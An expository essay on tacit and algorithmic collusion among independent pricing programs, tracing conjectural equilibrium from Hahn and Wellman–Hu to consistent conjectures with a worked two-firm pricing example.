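# Conjectural equilibrium and tacit collusion among independent learning agents

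## Tacit collusion, independent learners and a two-firm example

Economists call it tacit collusion when competing firms keep prices high without having agreed to do so. The OECD, which advises governments on competition policy, emphasises interdependence in its definition. Each firm picks its own most profitable strategy, and prices stay high because every firm recognises that its profits depend on what the others do. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) adopt this definition in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, their survey of pricing software. For example, two petrol stations at the same crossroads can see each other's prices, and each knows that the other will soon respond to a price cut.

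The same worry now applies to software. Many sellers let programs set their prices, and some of these programs learn by trying prices, recording the profits, and charging the more profitable prices more often. Programs owned by rival firms, each learning separately, might end up charging more than they would under competition. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) dates this idea, known as algorithmic collusion, to around 2015. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, produced such prices in simulation, and there is some field evidence too. A study by Assad and colleagues, cited by Bichler and colleagues, found that margins rose by 28% when both stations in a German local petrol duopoly adopted pricing software, while prices in local monopolies did not change. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that margins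 also did not rise where only one of two competitors adopted it. The software was therefore probably doing more than finding a better price for each station separately, since that would have helped monopolists too. How the two programs affected each other is harder to establish, because firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works.

High prices without an agreement are a puzzle because each firm could earn more by undercutting its rival. Members of a cartel can talk, so they agree on a price and on how to punish members who undercut it. Programs that never communicate have no obvious way to agree on either.

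They also fit badly into competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against price-fixing, requires an agreement, so firms that merely watch each other and raise prices in parallel do not break it. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, reports that scholars largely presume the statute does not reach separately learning algorithms, though no case has yet tested this. Sethi disputes the presumption. A court cannot observe a manager's thoughts, but it can run an algorithm in a simulated market and see whether it learns to reward high prices and punish low ones. Such a test would miss high prices that arise in other ways.

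### Collusive outcomes and collusion

Firms can charge high prices without colluding. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, explains the difference with a theory of collusion that economists have been developing since the 1960s. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (Cho and Williams, 2024) quotes the article's definition, under which firms collude when they use "strategies that embody a reward–punishment scheme", so that a firm is later rewarded for keeping to the high price or punished for departing from it. Harrington gives the example of a group of firms that lobbies the government for a minimum price. Consumers pay more, but the firms are not colluding, because no firm's price today influences what its rivals charge tomorrow.

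A collusive outcome, by contrast, is any set of prices above the competitive level, whatever produced it. Cho and Williams list what firms normally need in order to collude:

- communication, if only through correct expectations about each other's strategy;
- agreement, open or tacit, on the target price and on the punishment;
- enough patience for a future punishment to matter;
- the ability to follow plans that depend on a long history of past prices.

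They then build a model that lacks all four and still produces periods of near-cartel prices. The firms in that model should pass Sethi's test, since neither rewards or punishes anything.

### Best replies and the Nash price

A small example makes the temptation to undercut exact. Two firms sell similar but not identical products and have no costs. Firm i charges p_i, its rival charges p_j, and firm i sells

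q_i = A - B p_i + C p_j

units. A is what each firm would sell if both products were free. B measures how many sales a firm loses when it raises its own price by one unit, and C how many it gains when its rival does so. The demand function is the one in Cho and Williams; the illustrative values here are A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0.7. B has to exceed C, or the two firms could raise their prices together for ever without losing customers.

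Firm i's profit is its price times its sales, p_i (A - B p_i + C p_j). If the rival's price stays where it is, a small increase in p_i changes this profit at the rate A - 2B p_i + C p_j. The profit peaks where that rate is zero, which gives the firm's best reply, the most profitable price against a given price of the rival:

p_i = (A + C p_j) / (2B) = 0.5 + 0.35 p_j

Against a rival that charges 1, for instance, the best reply is 0.85. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of prices each of which is a best reply to the other, so that neither firm can gain by moving alone. With identical firms both prices are the same, and putting p on both sides of the formula gives p (2B - C) = A, or

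Nash price = A / (2B - C) = 1 / 1.3 ≈ 0.77

(Cho and Williams print 2A in the numerator, which does not follow from their best-reply formula.) Each firm then sells about 0.77 units and earns about 0.59. This is the competitive benchmark, even though the price is well above the cost of zero. Because the products differ, a firm that charges a little more than its rival loses only some of its customers. If the products were identical and the cheaper seller took the whole market, competition would push the price down to cost.

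A firm's best reply rises with its rival's price, by C/(2B) per unit in general and by 0.35 in the example. Economists call such prices strategic complements, a term from Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, in *Multimarket Oligopoly*. When the rival raises its price, some of its customers switch to the firm, and with more customers the firm does better at a higher price. Firms that choose quantities usually face strategic substitutes, where one firm's expansion makes the other want to produce less. Cho and Williams observe that the best-known simulations of algorithmic pricing all use markets with strategic complements. In such markets, a price increase by one firm gives the other a reason to raise its own price by a smaller amount, though a response of 0.35 is too weak to hold prices up by itself.

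### The joint-profit price and the gain from undercutting

Now let a single owner run both firms. At a common price p their combined profit is 2p (A - (B - C) p). Customers who switch between the two products no longer count as lost, so only the difference B - C restrains the price. The maximum lies at

joint-profit price = A / (2(B - C)) = 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.67

Each firm sells 0.5 units and earns about 0.83, which is 41% more than at the Nash price.

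If the two firms have separate owners, each has an incentive to undercut the other at this price. If firm 2 charges 1.67, firm 1's best reply is 0.5 + 0.35 × 1.67, or about 1.08. At that price firm 1 sells 1.08 units and earns 1.17, a gain of 0.34, while firm 2's profit falls from 0.83 to 0.15.

| Situation | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
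| Both at the Nash price | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Both at the joint-profit price | 1.67 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Firm 1 undercuts | 1.08 | 1.67 | 1.17 | 0.15 |

If each firm keeps choosing its best reply to the other's last price, their prices fall from 1.67 to 1.08, then to 0.88, 0.81 and 0.78, and eventually to 0.77. Prices can stay near 1.67 only if something prevents this decline.

Firms that forgo 0.34 in profit every period may just be using bad software. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would soon drop programs that grossly fail to optimise, so such programs could hardly become a concern for competition authorities. In the story that opens Harrington's article, however, two managers each adopt a learning program they do not understand, see that profits are higher than before, and keep it. In the example, a manager who judged the program by that comparison would see that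 profits had risen from 0.59 to 0.83, and would have no reason to look for the available 1.17. High prices that rest on an error could therefore last quite a while, provided that both firms make the error.

To compare results across markets, Calvano and colleagues rescale profits into an index:

profit index = (average profit per firm - Nash profit) / (joint-maximum profit - Nash profit)

The index is 0 when the firms earn what they would at the Nash price and 1 when they earn the joint maximum. In the example the denominator is about 0.24. Because the index uses the average of the two firms' profits, the undercutting case in the table scores only 0.30, even though firm 1's profit is very high. The index also rises faster than the price does, because profit changes little near its peak. At a common price of 1.22, halfway between the two benchmark prices, the index is already 0.75.

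### What an independent learner observes

Real sellers do not know A, B and C. Bichler and colleagues describe sellers as receiving bandit feedback, meaning that a seller sees the profit from the price it set but not what any other price would have earned. An independent learner learns from its own experience of this kind, without receiving messages from its rivals or sharing parameters with them. It treats the other agents "as part of the environment", in the words of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It may still observe the rival's posted price, as Calvano and colleagues' programs do, or estimate how that price moves with its own, as Cho and Williams's firms do.

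A simple learner keeps an estimate of the profit at each price it can charge. After every period, it moves the estimate for the price it charged some fraction of the way, say a tenth, towards the profit it earned. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks another at random, because otherwise the estimate for an untried price would never change. These random trials are called exploration, and they reduce profit when the price is a poor one.

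When a firm's rival is also learning, the firm's estimates go out of date. Suppose firm 2 stays at 1.67 long enough for firm 1's program to learn that a price of 1.08 earns 1.17. Then firm 2's program learns the same thing and also moves to 1.08. Firm 1's price now earns 0.73, less than the 0.83 that both firms earned before either cut its price. But one such period lowers firm 1's estimate only from 1.17 to 1.13, and it takes 14 of them for the estimate to drop below 0.83. Until then, the program keeps charging 1.08 because its estimate still partly reflects profits from when firm 2 charged 1.67.

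The mathematical guarantees for a single learner assume that the environment's rules stay fixed, and a rival that is also learning breaks that assumption. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, warns that independent learners may therefore fail to converge, though they sometimes perform well enough in practice. Two such programs are thus not guaranteed to find the Nash price, but this argument gives no reason to expect them to price above it.

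### Punishment or belief

The classic explanation of high prices without an agreement comes from the theory of repeated games, in which the same firms meet period after period. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, describe its core as the fear of retaliation. In the simplest version, which they credit to James Friedman, both firms charge the high price until one of them deviates, and from then on both charge the Nash price forever. A unit of profit next period is worth δ units today, where δ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for more patient firms. In the example, a firm that undercuts earns 1.17 once and 0.59 in every later period, while a firm that keeps to the high price earns 0.83 throughout. Keeping to the high price is therefore worthwhile if δ is at least about 0.58. The threat is also credible, since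 charging the Nash price is each firm's best reply once the other does so. The theory's weakness is that, with patient enough firms, a great many outcomes can be equilibria, including the Nash price, and the theorem does not explain how two programs that start from nothing would arrive at a high-price equilibrium.

A firm might also leave its price at 1.67 because it believes that its rival would match any cut at once. It then expects that cutting to 1.08 would bring both prices to 1.08 and lower its profit from 0.83 to 0.73, so it stays where it is. This requires no patience from the firm and no threat from the rival. The belief may be false, since the rival's best reply to a price of 1.08 is 0.88, and a rival that sets its price at the same moment cannot react at all. But if the firm never cuts its price, it may never see anything that contradicts the belief. If both firms act on beliefs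 that nothing they observe contradicts, they are in a conjectural equilibrium.

Punishment is not necessary for high prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) obtains them from simple routines that estimate demand and then choose the best price, with no learned threats. Two questions remain. Do beliefs about rivals' reactions explain the high prices that independent learners reach? And do learners settle on such beliefs, or does a firm that keeps experimenting eventually find out that its rival would not have followed a price change?

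## What a conjectural equilibrium is

Conjectural equilibrium grew out of a debate about unemployment. The standard model of a whole economy, which goes back to the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras, assumes that people can buy and sell as much as they like at the going prices, and that prices move until supply equals demand in every market. In this state, called a Walrasian equilibrium, everyone who wants to work at the going wage has a job. Keynesian economists doubted that real economies reach it. *Economic theory in an imperfect world* (Backhouse, 2020) describes a problem that Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1959. When prices do not balance supply and demand, people cannot all buy and sell as much as they want, so some workers, for instance, find fewer hours of work than they would like.

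Those workers could offer to work for less. To decide whether they would gain from this, they have to guess how many more hours they would get at a lower wage, so they no longer take the wage as given. Many models of the 1970s avoided the question by assuming that prices did not move. Akashi and Kodama point out in *合理的推測均衡について* ("On rational conjectural equilibrium") that this did not explain why nobody changes prices.

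### Hahn's traders

The British economist Frank Hahn argued that people's guesses could hold prices in place. In *Exercises in Conjectural Equilibria*, Hahn (1978) defines a conjecture as a trader's hypothesis about how a price change would alter the quantity the trader can buy or sell. An economy is in a conjectural equilibrium if, at the current prices and quantity limits, traders achieve the trades they want and no trader expects, based on their conjecture, to profit from changing a price.

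Suppose that a worker wants to work 40 hours a week at 20 euros an hour but finds only 30 hours of work. The worker believes that employers would take all 40 hours only if the wage fell to 14 euros. Weekly pay would then fall from 600 to 560 euros despite the longer hours, so the worker does not offer to work for less. The worker also believes that asking for more than 20 euros would mean losing the job. Employers might have taken all 40 hours at 19 euros, for weekly pay of 760 euros, but the worker never offers to work at that wage and so never finds out.

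This worker imagines a demand curve with a kink at the current wage, where a small increase would greatly reduce demand for the worker's labor and a small cut would add little. Citanna, Crès and Villanacci (1995), in *Underemployment of Resources and Self-confirming Beliefs*, note that the conjectures of Hahn's traders have this shape whenever the traders run into a quantity limit. According to Backhouse, Hahn held that an economy could get stuck in such a state even though prices were free to move and a Walrasian equilibrium was available. Backhouse adds that the conjectures could be partly arbitrary, and that requiring an equilibrium did not necessarily change this. If the worker had believed the truth about the 19-euro wage, the worker would have asked for it and the economy would have settled in a different state.

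### The search for rational conjectures

One way to remove the arbitrariness is to require conjectures to be correct. Hahn called such conjectures rational, and Akashi and Kodama restate the test formally. A trader's conjecture is rational if the trader prefers no other state in which markets clear and everyone else does the best they can given their own conjectures to the present one. Such a trader behaves as if it knew how everyone else would respond to anything it did, so the demand curve it imagines is the true one along its whole length.

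An equilibrium in which everyone passes this test may not exist. In Akashi and Kodama's example, two traders, a and b, exchange two goods. If b accepts a's price and chooses only how much to trade, a can set the price that suits a best, as a monopolist would. If a accepts b's price instead, b can do the same. Both results are conjectural equilibria, and so is a range of states between them, including the Walrasian one. But a prefers the first result to every other state in the range, and b prefers the second, so at least one of them fails the test in every state. Akashi and Kodama also credit David Gale's *A Note on Conjectural Equilibria* (1978) with a simple counterexample to the existence of rational conjectural equilibria.

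Something similar happens to the two price-setting firms with demand 1 - p_i + 0.7 p_j. Suppose each firm knows the other's best-reply formula and assumes that the other will follow it. Each then calculates that its best price is 0.89 and expects its rival to answer with 0.81. Both therefore charge 0.89, and neither sees the 0.81 it expected. Each firm's assumption would be correct if its rival simply replied to prices, but the rival is making the same calculation.

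Hahn concluded that it was "not fruitful" to look for rational conjectural equilibria. He thought one could at best hope that people conjecture Marshallian schedules, which are ordinary demand curves for a single good that omit repercussions in the rest of the economy.

Later work looked for weaker requirements that an economy could meet. Hahn had already found that equilibria with unsatisfied traders do exist if traders need to be right only about small changes around their current position. Economists studying markets with few sellers adopted this local version around 1980 and called it consistent conjectures. Akashi and Kodama instead let traders ignore any gain below some threshold. The lower the threshold, the more traders the economy needs before the theorem guarantees an equilibrium, and with no threshold it needs infinitely many. In that limit the rational conjectural equilibria are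 the Walrasian ones, because no single trader can influence prices. The theorem is little help with two firms, each of which has a large influence on the other.

*Rational responses and rational conjectures* is more critical of Hahn's test. According to a published review of this 1985 article, the test is so strong because it also requires the market's rules to be incentive compatible, so that nobody can gain by manipulating them. On this view, if only the conjectures must be rational, equilibria exist, and some of them are inefficient.

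Makowski (1987), in *Are 'Rational Conjectures' Rational?*, objects to the whole approach. He argues that rational conjectures, and the weaker "reasonable" ones that some economists had proposed, both depend on an invisible "deus ex machina" that does not optimise. To check whether one of two firms is right about its rival's response to a price cut, the theorist has to move that firm away from its best price and hold it there while the rival responds. But an optimising firm would have no reason to be there and might not stay. Makowski therefore considers these concepts unsuitable for explaining how optimising firms compete.

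Learning programs avoid part of this objection. A program that explores sometimes picks a price at random, even one it estimates to be less profitable, and can then record any response from its rival. Many pricing algorithms therefore already include the deus ex machina that Makowski finds missing from the theory, though a single random trial may be too short to show how a rival would respond to a lasting change.

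Akashi, who takes most of the responsibility for the paper's closing discussion, asks why we should expect conjectures to be rational at all. People change a belief when they learn from the consequences of their actions that it is wrong. In a conjectural equilibrium, their beliefs are right about the actions they take, so they have no reason to reconsider. Requiring rational conjectures therefore assumes that people eventually correct errors they have never noticed. This is a good argument about Hahn's worker, who has no reason to ask for 19 euros, but it is weaker for a program that explores. How much weaker depends on what the program learns from its trials.

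### A definition for learning agents

Hahn's traders guess how a whole market will respond and need not have any particular competitor in mind. When there are only two sellers, however, much of the market's response to one seller's price change is the other seller's response. A firm that knows its demand function only has to guess that response, so its conjecture about what it can sell becomes a conjecture about what its rival will do.

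Game theory offered a natural home for beliefs of this kind. Pierpaolo Battigalli developed a related equilibrium for games in an Italian thesis of 1987, and an English summary by Battigalli (2012) connects it with self-confirming equilibrium, which other game theorists introduced later. For programs that learn, the most useful definition is the one that the computer scientists Michael Wellman and Junling Hu gave in *Conjectural Equilibrium in Multiagent Learning* (1998). It needs four symbols:

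- a_i is the action that agent i takes, out of a set A_i of possible actions;
- s_i(a_1, ..., a_n) is the outcome that agent i actually gets and observes when the n agents take the actions a_1 to a_n;
- U_i is agent i's payoff, which depends on that outcome;
- c_i(a_i) is the outcome that agent i expects if it takes the action a_i. This function is its conjecture.

(Wellman and Hu write the conjecture as an s with a tilde.) The actions a_1*, ..., a_n* and the conjectures c_1, ..., c_n form a conjectural equilibrium if two conditions hold for every agent i:

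a_i* maximises U_i(c_i(a_i)) over all a_i in A_i

c_i(a_i*) = s_i(a_1*, ..., a_n*)

The first condition requires the agent to do what is best given its conjecture, and the second requires the outcome to be the one it expected. The first depends on the conjecture at every possible action, since the agent has to compare them all. The second checks the conjecture only at the action the agent takes, so a conjecture can be wrong about the other actions and still meet both conditions.

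The conjecture is also a function of the agent's own action alone, so an agent can have one without knowing how many rivals it has, what they want or whether they are learning. The conjecture may be a belief about how a rival will react, or just a record of what happened after each of the agent's past actions.

In the two-firm example, an action is a price, and the outcome consists of the rival's price and the firm's own sales. Suppose each firm believes that its rival always charges the same price as it does. It then expects to sell 1 - 0.3p units at a price of p, so its expected profit, p(1 - 0.3p), is highest at a price of 1.67. Each firm charges 1.67, sees its rival charge the same price, and sells 0.5 units, as it expected. Both conditions hold, and neither requires a firm to test its belief by cutting its price.

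### Nash and self-confirming equilibrium

Standard equilibrium concepts do not tolerate this kind of mistake. As Philippe Jehiel notes in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts* (2026), they typically assume that people have correct expectations about the consequences of their actions. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's conjecture has to match the true outcome at every action it could take, with the actions of the others held fixed:

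c_i(a_i) = s_i(a_i, a_-i*) for all a_i in A_i

Here a_-i* stands for the equilibrium actions of everyone except agent i. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore also a conjectural equilibrium in which the conjectures are right everywhere. In the example, a firm with the correct conjecture would cut its price from 1.67 because it would see that undercutting would raise its profit.

Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, begin with an observation that at first seems to rule out anything else. If every player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others have chosen, then their choices form a Nash equilibrium. Two firms that can see each other's posted prices would seem to satisfy this. But a firm that believes in matching does not treat the 1.67 it sees as its rival's choice. It thinks that the rival has chosen a rule, "charge what the other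 firm charges", and that 1.67 is merely what the rule currently gives. (Aumann and Brandenburger themselves use the word "conjecture" for a belief about what others will do, with no reaction involved.)

Self-confirming equilibrium, which Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced, lies between the two. Players may be wrong about what others would do in situations that never arise, but they understand the rules of the game. Whether 1.67 can be an equilibrium price then depends on those rules. If the firms set their prices once and simultaneously, and each firm knows this, neither can react to the other. A firm that sees its rival's price and knows its demand function can calculate that 1.08 would have been better. If the firms set prices every week, a rival could respond to a price cut the following week. A patient firm may keep its price at 1.67 because it wrongly believes that its rival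 would respond, and since neither firm ever cuts its price, neither sees what the other would have done.

| Equilibrium | What a firm has to be right about | Can both firms stay at 1.67? |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, with prices set once | The profit from every price, given the rival's price | No |
| Self-confirming | Everything it observes, and the rules of the market | Not if they set prices once; possibly if they meet repeatedly |
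| Conjectural | The outcome of the price it charges | Yes |

The self-confirming version may better describe human managers, who presumably know whether a competitor can react in time. A simple pricing program does not have the demand function, and it may have no model of what its rival can observe. Ordinary estimation error can give the program a belief that would be absurd for a manager, so the weaker concept suits the program better.

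Citanna and colleagues show how such an error can persist in a whole economy. In their model, people own goods they can either sell or consume. They believe the authorities will restrict sales if they bring more than a certain percentage of these goods to market, so they hold back the rest. The authorities never intervene, which is what people expected given how little they brought. Prices are at their Walrasian level, yet people trade less than would be good for them.

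The belief survives because people look only at the present day and have no reason to experiment. Anyone who brought everything to market one day would find out that there was no restriction. Citanna and colleagues list this lack of experimentation first among the conditions for their result. They prove that in almost every economy of this type the possible equilibria form a continuum, which includes a path from no trade to the full Walrasian outcome. Which equilibrium occurs depends on how pessimistic people were to begin with.

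### Too many equilibria

The two-firm market can also have many conjectural equilibria. Suppose each firm has a kinked conjecture like that of Hahn's worker, and believes that its rival would match a price cut but would not follow an increase. At any common price between 0.77 and 1.67, a cut that the rival matched would lower the firm's profit, and so would an increase that the rival ignored. Every price in this range is therefore a conjectural equilibrium. The firms can hold the same general belief about each other at the Nash price, at the joint-profit price or anywhere in between.

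Wellman and Hu's first theorem shows that, in a market where agents exchange goods, suitable conjectures can support almost any allocation acceptable to all of them as an equilibrium. Acceptable roughly means that no agent would rather keep the goods it started with. Under these conjectures, each agent correctly predicts the result of the action it takes, but expects any other action to turn out badly enough that it doesn't switch.

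Each of the two firms might believe, pessimistically, that the rival will respond to any price change by cutting its own price to zero. If it changed its price, a firm would then expect to earn at most 0.25, by charging 0.5. So it would keep its current price whenever it earned at least 0.25, which holds for any common price from about 0.27 to 3.06. The lowest of these prices is about a third of the Nash price, and the highest leaves the firms with almost no customers. Conjectural equilibrium alone therefore supports very low prices as well as collusive ones.

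Wellman and Hu's third theorem shows that there are infinitely many equilibria even if agents conjecture that prices depend linearly on their own demand. A straight line has two unknowns, an intercept and a slope, but an equilibrium supplies only one point on it. If an agent buys 10 units of a good at a price of 5, it may believe that the price would be 5 whatever it did, or that the price is 4 plus 0.1 for each unit it buys, or 3 plus 0.2 for each unit. All three beliefs predict a price of 5 at 10 units, but they differ about the price at 5 units. Beliefs with different slopes will usually lead the agent to buy different amounts, and for each amount some intercept makes the predicted price correct.

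A firm with a linear conjecture about its rival has the same problem. The prices it sees in equilibrium fit any conjectured slope, that is, any belief about how much the rival's price changes when the firm raises its own by one unit.

Learning might narrow down the choice of equilibrium. An agent that starts with the wrong slope makes wrong predictions, and it can use the errors to improve its estimate. Wellman and Hu tested this in a simulated market with six agents and three goods. One agent learned a linear model of how its own demand affected prices, and revised the model as new prices came in. The others took prices as given. In most runs the market converged to a conjectural equilibrium, but which one depended on the learner's initial slope.

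The learner ended up better off than if it had taken prices as given only when its starting slope coefficient was below about 0.03. This is probably because an agent that expects its purchases to raise the price buys less. Buying slightly less gets it a better price, as with any large buyer, but an agent that greatly overestimates its influence gives up profitable trades. As its demand settles at one level, its predictions become accurate there, so the errors vanish and it stops revising its beliefs. Its slope is still wrong, but the intercept compensates for the error at that level.

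The experiment shows that a learner can get stuck with its own mistaken conjecture, but it does not show collusion. Only one agent had a conjecture to learn, and a bad starting value mostly hurt that agent. Prices would end up near 1.67 only if both firms made errors in the same direction, each expecting the other to follow its price. Nothing in the definition or the theorems makes this more likely than the opposite error, in which each firm expects the other to move its price the other way and both charge less than the Nash price.

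The theory of repeated games also allows many outcomes, but it relies on punishments that a rival would really carry out. In a conjectural equilibrium the punishment can be imaginary, so what the firms might believe is even less constrained. Related theories also leave beliefs partly unexplained. In Jehiel's concept, people group similar situations together and form one expectation for the whole group, and Jehiel names explaining how they form these groups as a next step.

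Hahn writes in the abstract that one "naturally" wants a theory of how conjectures form. Without one, conjectural equilibrium permits collusive prices but does not predict them. An economist who observes two firms pricing at 1.67 can always find conjectures that fit, and could do the same if they priced at 0.77. But researchers can study where a pricing program's conjecture comes from. The program computes it from the prices it has tried and the responses it has recorded. If those data are systematically misleading, two separate programs could well err in the same direction.

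## How a conjectured reaction sets the price

In the two-firm example, the conjectured slope ν (nu) alone determines how far a shared error would raise prices. Economists call this slope the conjectural variation. A firm with ν = 0 expects no reaction from its rival, and a firm with ν = 1 expects its rival to match every change.

### From the slope to the price

Suppose firm i believes that its rival's price lies on a straight line,

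p_j = k + ν p_i

where k is the intercept. Putting this line into the demand function in place of p_j shows how many units the firm expects to sell:

A + C k - (B - C ν) p_i

A positive ν makes customers look more loyal than they are. With ν = 0.5, a firm that raises its price by one unit expects to lose 1 unit of sales directly and to get 0.35 back because its rival becomes dearer too. The increase seems to cost it only 0.65 units. Its expected profit is highest at

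p_i = (A + C k) / (2(B - C ν))

The firms in Cho and Williams's model use this rule when they allow for a reaction, and re-estimate k and ν as new prices come in.

In a conjectural equilibrium the forecast also has to be right. If both firms charge p, the line passes through that point only if k = (1 - ν)p. Substituting this and solving for p gives

p = A / (2B - C(1 + ν))

With ν = 0 this is the Nash price, and with ν = 1 it is the joint-profit price.

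| Conjectured slope ν | Intercept k | Price of both firms | Profit per firm | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 1.05 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 1 |

A slope of 0.5 moves the price less than a third of the way from 0.77 to 1.67, but it brings the firms more than half of the extra profit. Larger errors raise profits only up to ν = 1, where the price reaches the joint-profit level. Above that, profits fall, and as ν approaches B/C, or 1.43, the price approaches 3.33, where no customers are left. With a negative slope the firms charge less than the Nash price, such as 0.5 when ν = -1.

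Both firms gain only if both make the error. If firm 1 expects full matching and firm 2 expects no reaction, their prices settle at 1.28 and 0.95. Firm 1 then earns 0.49, less than at the Nash price, while firm 2 earns 0.90.

### Why the observed prices do not correct the slope

Suppose both firms start at the Nash price, and each is convinced that its rival will follow half of any price change. The conjectured line through that point has an intercept k of 0.38, which makes 0.98 look like the best price. Both firms charge 0.98, but each expected its rival to charge 0.87. If each firm attributes the error to the intercept and keeps the slope, it raises k to 0.49 and next charges 1.03. The price after that is 1.05, and the forecast errors there are nearly zero.

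The intercept offsets the error in the same way for any other slope between 0 and 1, as it did for the learner in Wellman and Hu's experiment. Cho and Williams call the resulting state self-confirming, although their firms, unlike Fudenberg and Levine's players, need not understand the rules of the market.

Steady prices therefore cannot refute a conjectured slope. To test it, a firm at 1.05 has to change its price, say to 1.15, and see whether its rival goes to 1.10. An economist who knows the demand function can use the formula to convert a common price of 1.05 into a slope of 0.5. But the formula assigns a slope to every price, whatever produced that price, so the calculation does not show that the firms hold any conjecture.

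### From Bowley to consistent conjectures

The idea of a conjectured reaction is older than game theory. In 1924 the British statistician Arthur Bowley found that he could not solve the problem of two producers choosing how much to sell without knowing how each one's output depended on the other's. This, he wrote, "depends on what each producer thinks the other is likely to do". *Conjectural Variations with Fewer Apologies*, a 1995 working paper by Hollway, quotes the passage and traces the idea's history. Ragnar Frisch named the concept in 1933 and distinguished conjectural coefficients from those that describe what really happens.

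A year later Heinrich von Stackelberg objected that Bowley's two producers could not both be right, because each acts as a leader and expects the other to follow, but neither follows. Wassily Leontief, reviewing Stackelberg's book in 1936, found an exception that he thought improbable but theoretically significant. Each seller might expect a definite adjustment from the other and be correct.

Economists took up Leontief's exception around 1980. Hollway suggests this was probably because rational expectations had by then become an accepted equilibrium concept. The best-known version is in Bresnahan's *Duopoly models with consistent conjectures* (1981). A conjecture is consistent if the conjectured slope equals the slope of the rival's actual best reply near the equilibrium. This is the local version of Hahn's test.

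To apply it to the example, we need to know how a firm with conjectured slope ν responds when its rival's price changes. If the firm starts from the prices it currently sees and expects its rival to move along the slope from there, its best price is

p_i = (A + C p_j) / (2B - C ν)

So when its rival's price rises by one unit, the firm raises its own by C/(2B - Cν). For ν = 0 this is the familiar 0.35. For ν = 0.5 it is 0.42, and for ν = 1 it is 0.54. Firms that expect no reaction underestimate their rival, and firms that expect full matching overestimate it. The conjecture is consistent where belief and response agree:

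ν = C / (2B - C ν)

or C ν² - 2B ν + C = 0. With B = 1 and C = 0.7 the solutions are 0.41 and 2.45. Only the smaller one is admissible. A firm's expected profit has a maximum only if B - Cν is positive, which requires ν to be below 1.43. With a slope of 2.45 the firm would believe that price increases win customers, so the condition would pick out its worst price instead of its best.

At ν = 0.41 both firms charge 0.99 and earn 0.69, for a profit index of 0.42. Two firms with correct beliefs about each other's reactions to small price changes would therefore still price well above the Nash level. They would not reach the joint-profit price of 1.67, which requires each firm to expect a reaction slope of 1. That belief always overstates the rival's reaction, because a slope of 1 is consistent only if C = 2B - C, that is, if B = C, and the demand function rules that out.

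Hollway finds a flaw in this kind of derivation. A firm that believes in a fixed line has no reason to respond to its rival's price, because it thinks its own price determines the rival's. This is why the rival's price does not appear in the first formula for p_i. Hollway writes that Bowley's theory "postulates reaction but generates none". The consistent slope of 0.41 therefore depends on firms keeping the slope but redrawing the line through the latest prices, which an adaptive program might well do but a firm with a settled theory of its rival would not.

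Even under that assumption, consistency alone does not give a unique answer. *Consistent Conjectures Equilibria* (1988) shows that every outcome satisfies the generalised definition that Bresnahan proposed in 1983. The figure of 0.41 comes from requiring straight lines as well as consistency.

### Why a firm might hold the consistent conjecture

Some economists defend consistency without assuming that firms arrive at it by reasoning. *The evolution of consistent conjectures* (Dixon and Somma, 2003) models a large population of firms that meet in random pairs, each with a fixed conjecture. Conjectures that earn more become more common, either because other firms imitate them or because firms with less profitable conjectures go bankrupt. With rising marginal costs, only conjectures close to the consistent one survive. *Conjectural Variations and Evolutionary Stability* (Müller and Normann,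 2005) extends the result to differentiated products and to firms that set prices.

In the example, two firms that both expect full matching earn 0.83 each. If a firm whose slope is 0.41 replaces one of them, it earns 0.95 and the remaining firm's profit falls to 0.58. Once most firms have a slope of 0.41, no other belief does better against them, because only a firm that knows its rival's real response maximises its actual profit. A firm with ν = 0 earns 0.68, slightly less than the 0.69 its competitors earn, and one with ν = 1 again earns 0.58.

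This makes high prices based on exaggerated beliefs look vulnerable, but the selection takes place across a population. Two programs that meet only each other, and whose owners are content with 0.83, face no such newcomer. Selection among fixed beliefs also doesn't establish whether two firms that revise their slopes in response to each other would reach 0.41.

### Quantities and identical products

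Most of this literature concerns firms that choose quantities, and its most quoted result looks like the opposite of the one above. Suppose two firms sell identical products at a market price of 1 minus their combined output. The slope ν is now the change a firm expects in its rival's output if the firm itself produces one more unit. *Conjectural Variation* (Rasmusen, 1999) illustrates the possible values with the oil market. If Britain's slope is -1, it believes OPEC would cut output by as much as Britain adds. At 0 it expects no change in OPEC's output, at 1 it expects OPEC to match the increase, and at 10 it expects OPEC to flood the market.

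In Dixon and Somma's version each firm's marginal cost is c times its output. A firm with slope ν lowers its output by 1/(2 + ν + c) units for each unit that its rival adds, so the consistent slope solves

ν = -1 / (2 + ν + c)

Without costs (c = 0), the only solution is ν = -1. A firm with this belief expects its rival to offset any change in its output, so it thinks its output does not affect the price, and it expands as long as the price is above cost. When both firms do this, the price falls to cost. The belief is also true near that point, because a firm that keeps producing until the price reaches zero will cut back by exactly one unit when its rival adds one.

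Perry (1982), in *Oligopoly and Consistent Conjectural Variations*, finds the same for any constant marginal cost. With rising marginal costs, consistent behaviour lies between perfect competition and the Cournot equilibrium, which is the Nash equilibrium of firms that choose quantities. For example, when c = 1, the consistent slope is -0.38 and the price is 0.45, compared with 0.33 under perfect competition and 0.50 in the Cournot equilibrium. If firms can enter freely and the definition of consistency accounts for entry, Perry finds that only competitive behaviour is consistent.

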